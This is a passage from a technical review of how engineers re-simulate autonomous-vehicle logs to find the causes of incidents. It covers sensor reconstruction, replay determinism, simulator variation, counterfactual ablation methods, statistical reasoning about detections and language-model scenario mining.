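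Under a crude rule, the test car was considered at fault unless it was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind, so a program that stopped for no reason could be counted as not at fault. However, only 6% of the not-at-fault collisions under replay followed braking harder than 4 m/s², so sudden stops explain few of them. Li and colleagues did not test whether their reactive traffic behaves like real traffic, so the results are better evidence against plain replay than for any particular replacement.

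*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,636 scenarios in which the test car leaves its recorded path and other vehicles have to respond. Replaying the recorded vehicles produced at least one collision with the test car in 83.46% of these scenarios. The researchers chose scenarios with this kind of conflict, so the figure doesn't apply to re-simulations in general.

Zhang and colleagues also explain why a traffic model can do well on an established test of realism and still react badly in a re-simulation. In that test, the model controls both the test car and the surrounding vehicles, so it can avoid a collision by coordinating them. It scores well if they all move much as they did in the log. In a re-simulation, the driving software controls the test car, and the traffic model has to respond to movements it did not generate.

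### Rebuilding the sensor data

To run perception in a closed loop, engineers need images and lidar points from positions the car never occupied. Recent simulators generate them by neural reconstruction, building a three-dimensional model of the scene from the log. AETHER represents the scene as many small, soft-edged ellipsoids, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. The computer adjusts the ellipsoids until the resulting images and lidar measurements match the recorded ones, and can then calculate what the sensors would measure from new positions.

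Images become blurred and contain holes or floating fragments away from the recorded path, where the log provides little information about the scene. AETHER repairs them with a second neural network trained on pairs of damaged reconstructions and real photographs.

Li and colleagues measured realism in several ways. One was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of the features that an image-recognition network finds in real and generated images. A lower FID means a closer match. They also ran two driving programs, UniAD and VAD, on the generated images and scored how well each detected the objects in them. For these scores, higher is better.

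| Measure | Real images | Generated, on the recorded path | Generated, 3 m to the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | – | 16.9 | 25.5 |
| UniAD detection score | 0.380 | 0.265 | 0.242 |
| VAD detection score | 0.202 | 0.170 | 0.149 |

AETHER had a lower FID than every other method tested, and the best of the others scored 37.4 on the recorded path. But FID describes a set of images as a whole, so it can be low even if one important pedestrian is missing. Detection scores are more relevant to an investigation. On images generated from three metres to the side of the recorded path, UniAD scores about 91% as high as on images generated from the path itself, but only 64% as high as on real images. Most of the loss comes from replacing real images with generated ones, which lowers the score even on the recorded path.

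Li and colleagues also compared the paths that the programs planned from real and generated images at the same recorded positions. The paths differed by about 0.4 m on average, which could be decisive beside a cyclist even if it might not matter on an empty road.

To limit how far engineers rely on the reconstruction, AETHER marks each time step as trusted or untrusted. In a trusted step, detection must score at least 90% of what it scores on images generated from the recorded path. This allowed the car to diverge sideways by 3 m for UniAD and 2 m for VAD. The car's heading must also stay within 10° of the recording. Of the collisions that were the driving program's fault, 64% happened during trusted steps. Engineers can't confidently blame the software for the rest, since the generated images may have contributed. The check doesn't limit divergence along the road, so every step of the braking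 example could count as trusted even though the simulated car ends up 20.6 m ahead.

The team compared generated lidar measurements with real ones they had kept out of the reconstruction. The median error in distance was about 8 cm, but the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, was 2.85 m, so most points were close to correct while a few were far off. In the bus case, errors like these could remove the few points on the feet or create false ones.

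The car may have recorded another vehicle only from behind. *RECAST* (2026) uses a generative model to fill in the unseen parts of such a vehicle from a single logged image. *Cam2Sim* (2026) turns camera recordings into scenes that run in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. It assesses these scenes partly by whether the driving software behaves as it did in the real recording, which is closer to what a reviewer needs than visual realism.

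*Point as Skeleton* (2026) describes a wider shift from reconstruction towards world models, neural networks that generate new scenes from patterns learned in training. The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, produces both camera and lidar data, including for situations the company's cars never encountered. Waymo's announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations, as The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out. A world model could be valuable for training and for testing rare events. In an investigation, though, engineers can't use what it generates behind a bus as evidence of who was standing there, because it is only a plausible guess.

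### Why the same log can give different results

Even open-loop replay through the original software can produce a different result the second time. Driving software consists of many programs that run at once and exchange messages, and the timing of those messages can vary between runs. The planner uses a new object list if it arrives 1 ms before planning starts, but if the list arrives 1 ms after planning starts, the planner uses the previous one, which may be 100 ms older.

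Several things can change this order. The operating system assigns threads, or sequences of instructions, to processor cores, and the assignment depends on what else the computer is doing. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026) examines the problem in ROS 2, a common open-source framework for robot software, where one slow task can delay a timer that should have started another task, and small differences at start-up can shift the timers relative to one another.

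The standard ROS 2 playback tool sends messages at a fixed rate even if the computer can't keep up, as a developer complains in the forum thread *Fast, accurate, robust replay in ROS2*. A slow computer may drop some messages, so the software never receives part of the log.

Replays can also vary because some prediction and planning methods use random numbers to sample possible movements. A program generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the log doesn't include the seed, the replay may sample different movements.

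The result of a sum can also vary between runs when a graphics processor (GPU) splits it into parts that finish in a different order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because 100,000,001 is rounded to 100,000,000, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* that rounding alone is repeatable, and that results vary only if something such as the order of operations changes. The differences are usually tiny, but one can move a detection score from just above a threshold to just below it, which removes the object from the list of detections.

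In *RSLCPP*, Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the effect with a program that works out a car's route from recorded lidar data. They ran it 100 times on each of several processors. In ordinary ROS 2, one processor gave identical results every time, two gave varying results, and one was too slow for the program to work at all. With the team's replay method, all the results were identical on every processor.

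Their method runs all the programs in a single thread and processes messages in a fixed order. Simulated time advances only after every ready task has finished, so a slow computer takes longer but produces the same result. In a separate test designed to be sensitive to order, 600 runs on six processors ended in exactly the same state, even though the team added random delays of up to 20 ms to each task. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (2026) instead runs tasks in parallel and achieves repeatable results by fixing the times at which each task reads and writes its data.

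A replay can give the same result every time and still differ from the original drive. By default, Sagmeister and colleagues' method treats computation as taking no simulated time. If a car braked late because its computer was overloaded, the replay would leave out that delay, and the software could brake on time in every run. Engineers can add artificial delays, but they first have to know how long the real ones were.

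In the SAE technical paper *Simulate, Validate, Repeat*, Phillips (2026) distinguishes two kinds of replay. Fixed-order replay runs tasks in one strict sequence, even if they ran in a different order in the car. It is useful for comparing software versions, because a difference between runs is then unlikely to come from timing. Reproduced-order replay follows the original sequence, so engineers can use it to investigate an incident. In both, a central coordinator controls when each task may start, and a virtual clock replaces real time.

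Reproduced-order replay presumably requires the car to record the order in which its tasks ran, as well as its sensor data. A log made only for viewing might not include that order. Phillips's abstract describes the method but gives no test results. Apex.AI's product page *Simulate, Validate, Repeat* (2025), which has almost the same text, listed reproduced-order replay as "coming soon".

### How much simulators vary

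Chance and colleagues measured the variation in the CARLA simulator, which runs on a game engine. They created six scenes at a junction, with vehicles and pedestrians following scripted paths, and ran each scene 1,000 times. They used no self-driving software, so any variation came from the simulator and the computer. For each moment, they calculated the standard deviation of every road user's position across the runs and reported the largest value.

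In the scenes with only pedestrians, the variation was negligible. It reached 3 cm with two vehicles and no collision, and 59 cm when a vehicle hit a pedestrian. About five seconds after that collision, a second car that had not been involved also began to vary. The team kept the variation below 1 cm by limiting processor load to 75% and ignoring everything after a collision. Re-simulations that continue past an impact are therefore doubtful evidence of what would have happened next.

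A few reruns may not be enough to reveal a deviation. In an early trial of 1,000 runs, 997 were practically identical and three deviated by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, a batch of 100 runs has about a 74% chance of containing no deviant run.

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, examined whether variation between runs changes a test's outcome. They used five combinations of simulator and driving software, generated 1,000 random tests for four of them and 100 for the slowest, and ran every test ten times. The tests checked requirements such as staying in lane and keeping a safe distance from other vehicles. For the least stable requirement in each combination, the share of tests that passed in some runs and failed in others was 1%, 6%, 16%, 40% and 74%.

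Two of the researchers then watched reruns of 40 unstable tests. Only one was physically impossible, because the streets vanished from under the car. In the others, the car behaved erratically or did something slightly different, such as hitting a vehicle that it avoided in another run. Discarding runs that look wrong would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

Some simulators vary less than this. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially unstable in CARLA and none were in MetaDrive, another open-source simulator.

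Engineers can estimate this variation by rerunning the simulation before they change anything. When Li and colleagues did this with AETHER, about 5% of episodes with one driving program and 6% with another switched between ending in a collision and ending without one. Using a coarser model of the road surface changed the outcome in only 2% to 3% of episodes, so its effect was indistinguishable from that of an ordinary rerun. Removing the network that repairs the images changed the outcome in 10% to 15%.

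## Changing one factor and running the log again

Once engineers know how much a result varies between identical replays, they can change one thing in the log or the software and check whether the result changes by more than that. They usually apply the but-for test, which counts a factor as a cause if the behaviour disappears when that factor alone changes. Suppose a car braked on an empty road. If the software no longer brakes after engineers delete a stray reflection from the lidar data, the reflection was a cause. Removing an input or a component to test its effect is called an ablation.

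### Deleting a cluster of lidar points

Suppose a log contains a cluster of 12 lidar points beside the road, and the perception software reports a pedestrian there with a confidence of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The software lists any object that scores at least 0.50. Engineers suspect that the cluster caused the detection, so they delete those points and run the software on the log again.

| Change to the log | Runs | Average confidence | Range |
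|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.62 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Delete 12 unrelated points, in a different place each time | 99 | 0.61 | 0.56–0.63 |
| Delete the suspected cluster | 20 | 0.21 | 0.20–0.22 |

The unaltered runs vary by only 0.02, so ordinary variation can't explain a fall of 0.41. The network might still react badly to any missing points, so the engineers also make 99 deletions of unrelated points as a control. The largest fall in confidence from any of these is 0.06. If the suspected cluster were no more important than the others, deleting it would have a 1 in 100 chance of causing the largest fall.

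That calculation is fair only if the control points resemble the suspected ones. Removing 12 points scattered over a wall that returns thousands would barely affect perception, so engineers should choose control points in tight clusters on small objects such as posts, at a similar distance to the suspected points.

Investigators should also compare the confidence scores as well as the object lists, because a score just above the threshold can fall below it by chance. They also need to delete the lidar cluster for long enough. Many systems combine several lidar sweeps and keep tracking an object after it disappears, so deleting the cluster from one sweep may change nothing even if the detection depended on it.

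Deleting lidar points leaves an artificial gap, because without a foot in the way the laser pulses would have continued to the road or a wall and returned from there. A network trained without such gaps may respond to the gap itself. Engineers can check this by filling the gap with points that the lidar measured on the same surface before the object arrived. If the network's confidence stays low, the gap did not cause the low confidence.

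The opposite experiment is to copy the cluster into a log of a similar street where nobody was present. If perception now reports a pedestrian, those points alone are enough to produce the detection in that kind of scene. For the pedestrian behind the bus, engineers could copy the points from the pedestrian's feet into the space under another stopped bus.

### Where the but-for test misleads

If two causes are each enough to produce the behaviour, removing only one won't change it, so each can look irrelevant when tested alone. Suppose the software had also seen the pedestrian a few seconds earlier and was still tracking them. Engineers can delete the cluster, clear the earlier track, or do both.

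| Lidar cluster | Earlier track | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0.62 |
| Deleted | Kept | 0.58 |
| Kept | Cleared | 0.57 |
| Deleted | Cleared | 0.08 |

Changing either factor alone leaves the pedestrian on the list, so neither passes the but-for test. Only the last run shows that the detection needed at least one of them. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten suspected factors have 1,024 combinations.

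*Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, describes a failure in a recording from Apollo, Baidu's open-source automated driving system. The lidar points clearly showed two pedestrians, but the system listed neither. The camera detector had missed them, and the fusion module, which combines the sensors' data, was disregarding the detections it received. Correcting the camera detector's output made no difference until the researchers also corrected the fusion module.

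Several factors can also pass the test at once. *RVPLAYER* (Choi, Cheng and Zhang, 2022), a study of accidents involving drones and small ground robots, gives the example of a delivery drone that crashed in a sharp turn. Days earlier, an attacker had raised one control setting from 0.6 to 5.7, and the drone flew normally until it had to turn in a strong gust. In re-simulation, the crash disappeared when the researchers either restored the setting or removed the wind, so both were causes. Engineers would call the setting the root cause because a drone should be able to turn in that wind, but this is a judgement about how drones ought to work, which the but-for test can't provide.

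A change that prevents the behaviour may also be a poor repair. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) studied accidents in LAV, an open-source driving program. In one type, the car stopped suddenly in response to the wrong traffic light. An automated search found that raising the program's braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 prevented the stop. The stop did depend on the threshold, but the mistake was responding to that light, and a car with such a high threshold might drive through real red lights. In 200 further cases, the car completed its mission more often with the researchers' altered settings than with the original ones. However, these cases were slight variations on the original runs, so the test is weak evidence about ordinary red lights.

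Drastic changes are the least informative. Freezing the car at the start would prevent most collisions without explaining any of them. Feng and colleagues therefore require the car to drive almost as before until shortly before the accident:

Σ ‖*s*(*t*) − *s*′(*t*)‖ < *ε*.

Here *s*(*t*) is the car's state, including its position and speed, at time *t* in the original run, *s*′(*t*) is its state in the altered run, and *ε* is a small limit. The sum leaves out the last moments before the accident, when the two runs have to differ.

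### Replacing a module's output with the correct one

Engineers can delete lidar points, but if they delete the output of a whole module, the next module has nothing to work with. In *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) instead replace the output with a correct version. Their simulator has the exact position and future path of every road user, so it can supply a perfect object list or perfect predictions. It can also bypass the control software and move the car exactly along its planned path.

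Nobody has a perfect planner, so the researchers test planning by elimination. They correct the output of all the other modules at once, and if the car still breaks a rule, they attribute the violation to planning. Otherwise they correct perception, prediction, control and localisation (the car's estimate of its own position) one at a time until the violation disappears.

Investigators have to test perception before prediction, or they might wrongly blame prediction for a collision. Perfect predictions could prevent a collision that began with a perception error, because they would overwrite the error before it reached planning.

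The researchers then look for the last moment at which starting to correct the module's output would still have prevented the violation. They first correct the output from the middle of the drive onwards. If that prevents the violation, the last such moment is in the second half, and if not, it is in the first. They keep halving the remaining stretch, so searching 1,000 messages takes about ten reruns. The search assumes that starting the correction earlier never makes the outcome worse.

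Because timing varies between runs, Wan and colleagues match messages by the car's position, speed and acceleration, rounded to fixed steps. For one fault they had deliberately added to the software, their method picked the wrong message, though it was within a second of the right one. They suspect the mismatch occurred because the car never returned to some of the original states in the rerun.

Wan and colleagues identified the faulty module for all eight real bugs they tested. Seven of those bugs were in planning, so always choosing planning would have given the right answer for seven of them. The injected faults are a better test of the method on the other modules.

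Their search stops at the first faulty module, which is a weakness when several modules are faulty. Wang and colleagues designed interventional root cause analysis (IRCA) for perception systems with more than one fault. They treat perception as a network of modules whose branches merge.

1. Where branches merge, they correct the output of the shortest branch. If the merged result becomes correct, they examine that branch further and set the others aside. If it stays wrong, they suspect the merging module and continue with the other branches.
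2. Within a chain of modules, they correct the output of the first half. If the failure persists, the second half must contain a fault, because it fails even with correct input.
3. They check the first half separately by looking at its own output, since a fault further along could hide the effect of correcting it.
4. They keep dividing the chain until they have cleared or blamed every module.

Wang and colleagues tried this on their own test car, which ran Autoware, another open-source ADS. The car failed to detect a pedestrian standing 13 m ahead, close to a parked car. Autoware searched the lidar data with both a neural network and a program that groups nearby points. Correcting only the grouping program's output restored the detection. In another test, the car missed a traffic cone 10 m ahead. The neural network had failed to detect it, and a later check on the same branch was also faulty,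 so the researchers corrected both.

The method can also rule out a suspected cause. In simulation, an Autoware car stopped in front of an uphill ramp. The analysis ruled out object recognition, and the researchers then discovered that the planning module was also reading the unfiltered lidar points, in which the ramp looked like an obstacle. A reviewer who checked only the object list could easily have missed this fault, which Autoware's developers confirmed.

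Wang and colleagues compared the methods by F1 score, which is high only if a method names most of the faulty modules and few healthy ones. On faults that developers had reported in Autoware, IRCA averaged 95% and Wan and colleagues' method 67%. The gap was much smaller with one injected fault (97% against 91%) than with two (89% against 57%). The earlier method's perfect record on real bugs is therefore probably partly due to each bug having only one faulty module.

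Several different sets of faults could explain some failures, and the researchers scored IRCA generously by comparing each answer with the set it matched best. When they required every fault from every set, IRCA's score on the system that combines cameras and lidar fell from 97% to 78%. An engineer may need only one set to repair a single failure, but needs all of them to remove every weakness.

### Changing the scene, then the settings

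Correcting a module's output can show where a failure began, but not which object in the scene triggered it or which setting made the car respond. Feng and colleagues look for both the object and the setting. In one of their examples, LAV stopped in the middle of a roundabout with a red truck ahead. LAV uses a neural network to estimate from camera images how likely it is that the car should brake, and its braking threshold was 0.1. The truck looked enough like a red light to raise the estimate to about 0.2.

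The researchers rebuild the accident in a simulator from the recorded positions of the car and other road users, then search for the smallest change to the scene that prevents it. They can alter a traffic light, the weather, or a vehicle's colour, position or speed, and they prioritise objects close to the car and in front of it. In one case, removing a truck was enough to keep the car moving.

This gives them two similar runs, one with the accident and one without. They compare the messages between modules to find which module's output diverged first, using the first few seconds to judge how much difference is normal. Finally, they search that module's settings. Raising LAV's braking threshold prevented the stop, but raising its maximum speed did not.

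Both searches use a genetic algorithm, which tries many combinations of changes, keeps the most successful, and mixes and alters them to produce the next batch. Narrowing the search to one module is essential because Apollo has 1,114 settings, while its four main modules have between 55 and 222 each. When the researchers searched all the modules at once, they found no answer within 12 hours.

The method found no setting that caused two of the 12 accident types. These two types account for seven of the 144 accidents. In one, other vehicles hit the car from the side or behind while it was stationary. In the other, LAV had no feasible route to its destination and drove off the road. The software lacked the features to handle either situation, so no change of settings would have helped, and a search limited to settings can't identify a missing feature as the cause.

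Two of the methods agree on what appears to be the same bug, in which Apollo stopped for two obstacles although it had room to pass. Wan and colleagues compared the code that ran for the faulty planning message with the code that ran for a good one. This narrowed 400,000 lines to 53, including the check for sufficient space. The underlying problem was a fixed sideways safety margin. Feng and colleagues identified the same margin with a different method, and prevented the stop by reducing it from 0.6 to 0.2. The agreement is encouraging, but both teams took the case from the same earlier collection of bugs, so its cause was already known.

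### Recreating wind and other disturbances

A re-simulation can also give the wrong answer because it leaves out forces that acted on the real vehicle. Choi and colleagues estimate these from the log. They use a model to calculate how the vehicle should have accelerated in response to its commands, and subtract the result from the acceleration it actually had:

disturbance = actual acceleration − predicted acceleration.

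For example, if the brakes should have produced an acceleration of −5 m/s² but the car's actual acceleration was −3 m/s², the disturbance is +2 m/s². The researchers apply the same disturbance when they rerun the event with a different setting. This works well for a gust or a slope but would be less reliable on ice, where the lost braking depends on how hard the car brakes, so a disturbance recorded during hard braking would be too large for a rerun with gentle braking.

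In 18 tests on drones and small ground robots, Choi and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find the smallest change that would prevent the accident. In 12 tests, someone had tampered with one or two settings. In the other six, an outside force such as wind caused the accident, and the method correctly identified it as the cause. These six tests are a useful control because a method that always found a bad setting would have failed them.

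Choi and colleagues also compared altered replays with real flights. They flew a drone around a square route and changed three settings during the flight. Later that day they flew it again with some of the changes left out, five times for each combination. The altered replays of the first flight stayed close to these new flights. The flights had only a light breeze and no accidents, so they provide less evidence about crashes in strong wind. For self-driving cars, the team used recorded drives only to detect false satellite positions, by comparing the satellite and lidar positions with where the car ended up.

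### Reading causes from the recording alone

*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) analyses accident recordings without rerunning them. It first removes the parts of a recording unrelated to the accident, which cut 62% of the frames and kept 94% of the critical ones. At each remaining critical moment, it compares the car's planned path with the movements the software predicted for other road users and with the movements they then made in the recording.

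A set of rules then assigns causes. If the software had ignored the vehicle that the car later hit, the assigned cause is the priority it gave that vehicle. If the plan was safe given the predicted movements but not the real ones, the cause is the prediction. If the predictions were right and the plan still led to a collision, the cause is the planning. If the plan was safe and the car did not follow it, the cause is a loss of control, such as a skid.

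These rules identify errors that came before the crash, but they do not test whether the crash would have happened without those errors. In one simulated accident, an Apollo car overtook a vehicle at a junction and failed to predict the path of another. By the time it predicted the path correctly, it was travelling at 39 km/h, less than 14 m from the other vehicle. The report lists prediction, planning and skidding as causes. If the other vehicle had been stationary, stopping within 14 m would have required braking at about 4.2 m/s², which is possible on a dry road but may not be in rain or snow. Rerunning the accident once with a dry road and once with correct predictions would show whether either change prevents the crash.

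Sun and colleagues found causes for 103 of 110 accidents. All the accidents took place in rain or snow. Because "out of control" was among the causes of all 103, it does little to explain why any one of them happened.

A language model that reads logs might suggest a plausible cause much faster than a person could, but engineers would still have to change the suspected factor and run the log again to check it.

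### From simulated faults to real fleets

The table compares the main tests. The researchers themselves made the comparisons, and the test cases differ too much to rank the tests by success rate.

| Source | Test cases | Success | Compared with | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 8 real bugs and 39 injected faults in Apollo | Right module in all 47, right message in 46 | Half a day or a day for a person to understand one drive | 2–4 minutes for real planning bugs, 15–20 on average for injected faults elsewhere |
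| Wang and colleagues | 7 groups of reported faults and 12 of injected faults in Autoware | F1 of 95% on reported faults | 75% for the best of three other methods | 4.7 minutes on average for reported faults |
| Feng and colleagues | 144 simulated accidents in Apollo and LAV | A responsible setting for 10 of 12 accident types | No answer in 12 hours when searching all modules | 76% of the time goes on searching the settings |
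| Choi and colleagues | 18 accidents with drones and ground robots | Right cause in all 18 | An earlier method, which located 6 of the 12 cases of tampering | 33–141 minutes |
| Sun and colleagues | 110 simulated accidents, and 1,206 more with injected faults | Causes for 103 of the 110, right cause for 1,064 of the 1,206 | No other method of finding causes | No reruns |

Injected faults make it easy to check whether a method found the right cause, but they are often cruder than real faults. One of Sun and colleagues' faults made Apollo ignore every road user it detected. Wang and colleagues injected errors into the outputs of individual modules, and their method then corrected the same outputs, so each correction exactly reversed the fault. A real neural network may fail only for a certain kind of pedestrian in a certain light. Replacing its output with a correct one shows that the network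 failed, but not why.

A real log also lacks a simulator's perfect record of the scene. When Wang and colleagues tested their own car on the road, a person at the site noted what was really there. For a past drive, engineers can label the objects by hand, or use the later part of the recording to find out where road users went, as Sun and colleagues do. Neither approach helps with a person the sensors never detected.

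Replacing outputs also requires modules whose outputs engineers can read. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that in an end-to-end system, their method could identify the object that triggered an accident but not the module or setting responsible. Deleting lidar points works with both modular and end-to-end systems because it changes only the input. It is also more useful for investigating surprising behaviour that did no harm, since most of these methods start with a failure and look for a way to prevent it.

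Feng and colleagues used simulated accidents partly because companies rarely publish data from real ones. A company that operates a fleet has its own logs and the exact software that was in each car, and it can repeat a test on many similar events. If deleting the points under one bus removes a pedestrian from the object list, engineers can try the same deletion on every log in which the software reported a pedestrian behind a bus. They may find that the points matter in most of these events, or that the software usually relies on an earlier detection and the first case was unusual.

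Fleets also provide unplanned comparisons, such as drives through the same junction before and after a map update. These are weaker evidence than a controlled rerun because traffic and weather also change, but the other drivers are real, so their reactions don't depend on a traffic model. If a rerun suggests that the old map caused the car to brake, and cars with the new map no longer brake there, the two results support each other. If the cars still brake, either the rerun was wrong or something else at the junction is enough to cause the braking by itself.

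## Telling ability from noise and coincidence

A rerun can show that the lidar points under one bus caused one detection, but not whether those points came from a person's feet or from stray reflections that happened to appear while somebody was standing there. To find out, engineers need to know how often the software reports a pedestrian behind a bus when nobody is there, and how often it misses someone who is.

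### One match among half a million passes

The numbers in this example are invented. A pedestrian is hidden behind the bus in 2% of the car's passes by a stopped bus. Noise alone produces a ghost pedestrian in 0.1% of passes, whether or not anyone is there. A car with a real ability to detect hidden pedestrians would detect 10% of them.

A detection matches a hidden pedestrian by chance in 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002 of passes, or 2 per 100,000. It matches one through ability in 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 of passes, or 200 per 100,000. A match in a single pass is therefore about 100 times as likely if the ability is real.

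How convincing that is depends on how plausible the ability was beforehand. Suppose an engineer gave it a probability of 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 100, giving 100 to 999, or a probability of 100 / 1,099 ≈ 9%. An engineer who started at 1 in 10 would end at about 92%. A clear line of sight through the gap under the bus is a good reason to start with a higher probability.

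Even the 9% assumes that the engineer picked the pass before knowing what was in it. In the Cheeky Pint interview, Dolgov said Waymo gave about half a million rides a week. If each ride passes one stopped bus, that makes 500,000 passes, and noise alone would produce about ten matches every week. The probability of at least one is above 99.99%. Engineers who went looking for a striking log would therefore find one whether or not the car had the ability, so finding it would leave the probability that the car has the ability at about 1 in 1,000.

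A more detailed match is better evidence. Suppose only one chance match in 20 also has the right position, direction and timing, while nearly all real detections do. The ratio rises to 2,000 to 1, and for a pass picked in advance, the first engineer's probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to 67%. The fleet would still produce a chance match this good about every two weeks. Reviewers have to decide what counts as a good match before they watch the pedestrian emerge, because many paths look right in hindsight.

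There were also more chances for coincidence than the bus passes alone, because a detection behind a lorry or a hedge would have impressed the same engineers. If 20 kinds of event could have caught their attention, each with ten chance matches a week, they would have had 200 matches a week to choose from.

### Comparing detection rates

The number of matches is much more informative than the best match. In the example, a week of driving would contain about ten matches from noise alone and about 1,000 if the ability were real. To count them fairly, engineers fix a search rule in advance, such as "every pass in which a stopped bus blocks the cameras' view of the road behind it for at least one second". The rule must not depend on pedestrian detections, or it would leave out the passes in which the software missed someone.

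A reviewer then decides whether a person was behind each bus, without looking at the object list from the drive. The evidence can come from later in the log, another car or a roadside camera. Passes in which the sensors detected the person before the bus arrived belong in a separate group, since ordinary tracking could explain the later detections.

Suppose the search returns 20,000 passes, and 400 of them have a hidden person. The table gives the number of pedestrian reports to expect under each of three explanations.

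| Explanation | Reports in 400 passes with a hidden person | Reports in 19,600 passes without one |
|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | 0 or 1 | 20 |
| Real ability plus noise | 40 | 20 |
| Software that guesses a person behind one bus in ten | 40 | 1,960 |

Successes alone can't show whether the software detected feet or guessed at random. Random guessing would produce just as many impressive logs, and only the false alarms would distinguish it from detection.

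The two groups of passes also have to be similar in other respects. A busy bus stop has more people behind the bus and more people on the pavement whose reflections can create ghosts. Ghosts could therefore appear more often when people are behind the bus, even if the software detected nobody there. Engineers can reduce this problem by comparing passes at the same stop, at the same time of day and with similar numbers of visible pedestrians.

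Some errors will remain. If a person stands behind the bus and walks away without coming into view, the reviewer will probably record that nobody was there, and a correct detection will count as a false alarm. A test on a closed course, with a person behind the bus in a randomly chosen half of the passes, avoids this uncertainty but covers fewer kinds of bus, road and weather.

### When no failures have occurred

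A small test may produce no false alarms at all, which doesn't mean that the false-alarm rate is zero. If each pass has probability *p* of a false alarm, the probability of none in *n* independent passes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients. With no false alarms in 300 passes, the upper limit is 1%, ten times the example's true ghost rate of 0.1%. At 0.1%, 300 passes would still have a 74% chance of producing no ghosts. Engineers would need 3,000 passes without a false alarm to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

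The passes have to be independent. Three thousand lidar sweeps of one bus are closer to one trial than to 3,000, because the same reflection can persist from sweep to sweep. A software update may also change the rate, in which case passes recorded before the update can't be used to estimate the new rate.

The limit is also a poor substitute for a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that a deliberately cautious bound may backfire in later calculations, and recommend using all the available information about the likely rate. In the bus example, about 67% of reported pedestrians are real at a ghost rate of 0.1%. If engineers used the 1% upper limit instead, the calculated figure would fall to 17%, and they might programme the car to ignore detections that are usually correct.

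### Searching logs with a sentence

Finding every comparable pass is difficult because logs aren't labelled with situations such as "stopped bus hiding a pedestrian". Scenario mining is the automated search for such situations. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan driving dataset, used a conventional method. The team calculated simple attributes across the dataset, such as a vehicle's speed or whether it occupied two lanes, and combined them into database queries. They checked 100 examples of each scenario type by hand and ended with 73 types.

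The nuPlan team prioritized precision (the share of results that are correct) over recall (the share of relevant events that the search finds), which makes sense when collecting test cases. A rate comparison also needs good recall, or at least a search whose misses are unrelated to whether the software detected the pedestrian.

Newer methods accept a description in ordinary language. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 10,000 queries built from 1,000 logs in the public Argoverse 2 dataset, each log lasting 15 to 20 seconds. The benchmark pairs 8,000 queries with logs that contain the described event and 2,000 with logs that do not. The paper's search method, RefProg, gives a language model a list of simple functions, such as "turning" or "being crossed by", which the model combines into a short program. The program runs on the tracks of objects that perception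 software has already found. To find a vehicle with a jaywalking pedestrian crossing in front of it, the program looks for vehicles being crossed by a pedestrian who is not on a crosswalk.

The main score, HOTA-Temporal, is higher when a method finds the right objects, follows each one consistently and does so only while the event is happening. Timestamp balanced accuracy is the average of the share of relevant moments that the method finds and the share of irrelevant moments that it rejects, so guessing scores about 50. It does not depend on the objects' positions. Both scores have a maximum of 100.

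| Benchmark | Method | HOTA-Temporal | Timestamp balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Keep every object of the type named in the query | 19.2 | 55.0 |
| 2025 | GPT-5 without the prepared functions | 37.2 | 62.3 |
| 2025 | RefProg | 50.1 | 74.6 |
| 2025 | Best challenge entry | 53.4 | 76.6 |
| 2026 | RefProg | 26.27 | 68.07 |
| 2026 | AutoMine | 36.38 | 77.21 |
| 2026 | HYU_OASIS, the winner on HOTA-Temporal | 38.50 | 74.32 |

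The 2025 figures come from the conference version, *RefAV* (2026). According to the *RefAV* code repository, the organisers increased the number of annotated visual events from 120 to 600 and gave every description both positive and negative examples, so the lower scores in 2026 don't mean that the methods got worse.

Better perception would solve only part of the problem. RefProg's 2025 score rose from 50.1 to 64.8 when it used hand-labelled tracks instead of automatic ones. Many of the remaining errors come from the generated programs. Davidson and colleagues found that language models often reverse a relationship, so a search for bicycles in front of a car returns cars in front of bicycles.

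Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, address this by running each program on real logs, summarising its output and asking the language model to correct the program. They also reword queries to make the results more stable, but forbid changes such as replacing "stopped" with "parked". This distinction is essential in a study of buses, because passengers get off a stopped bus but rarely a parked one.

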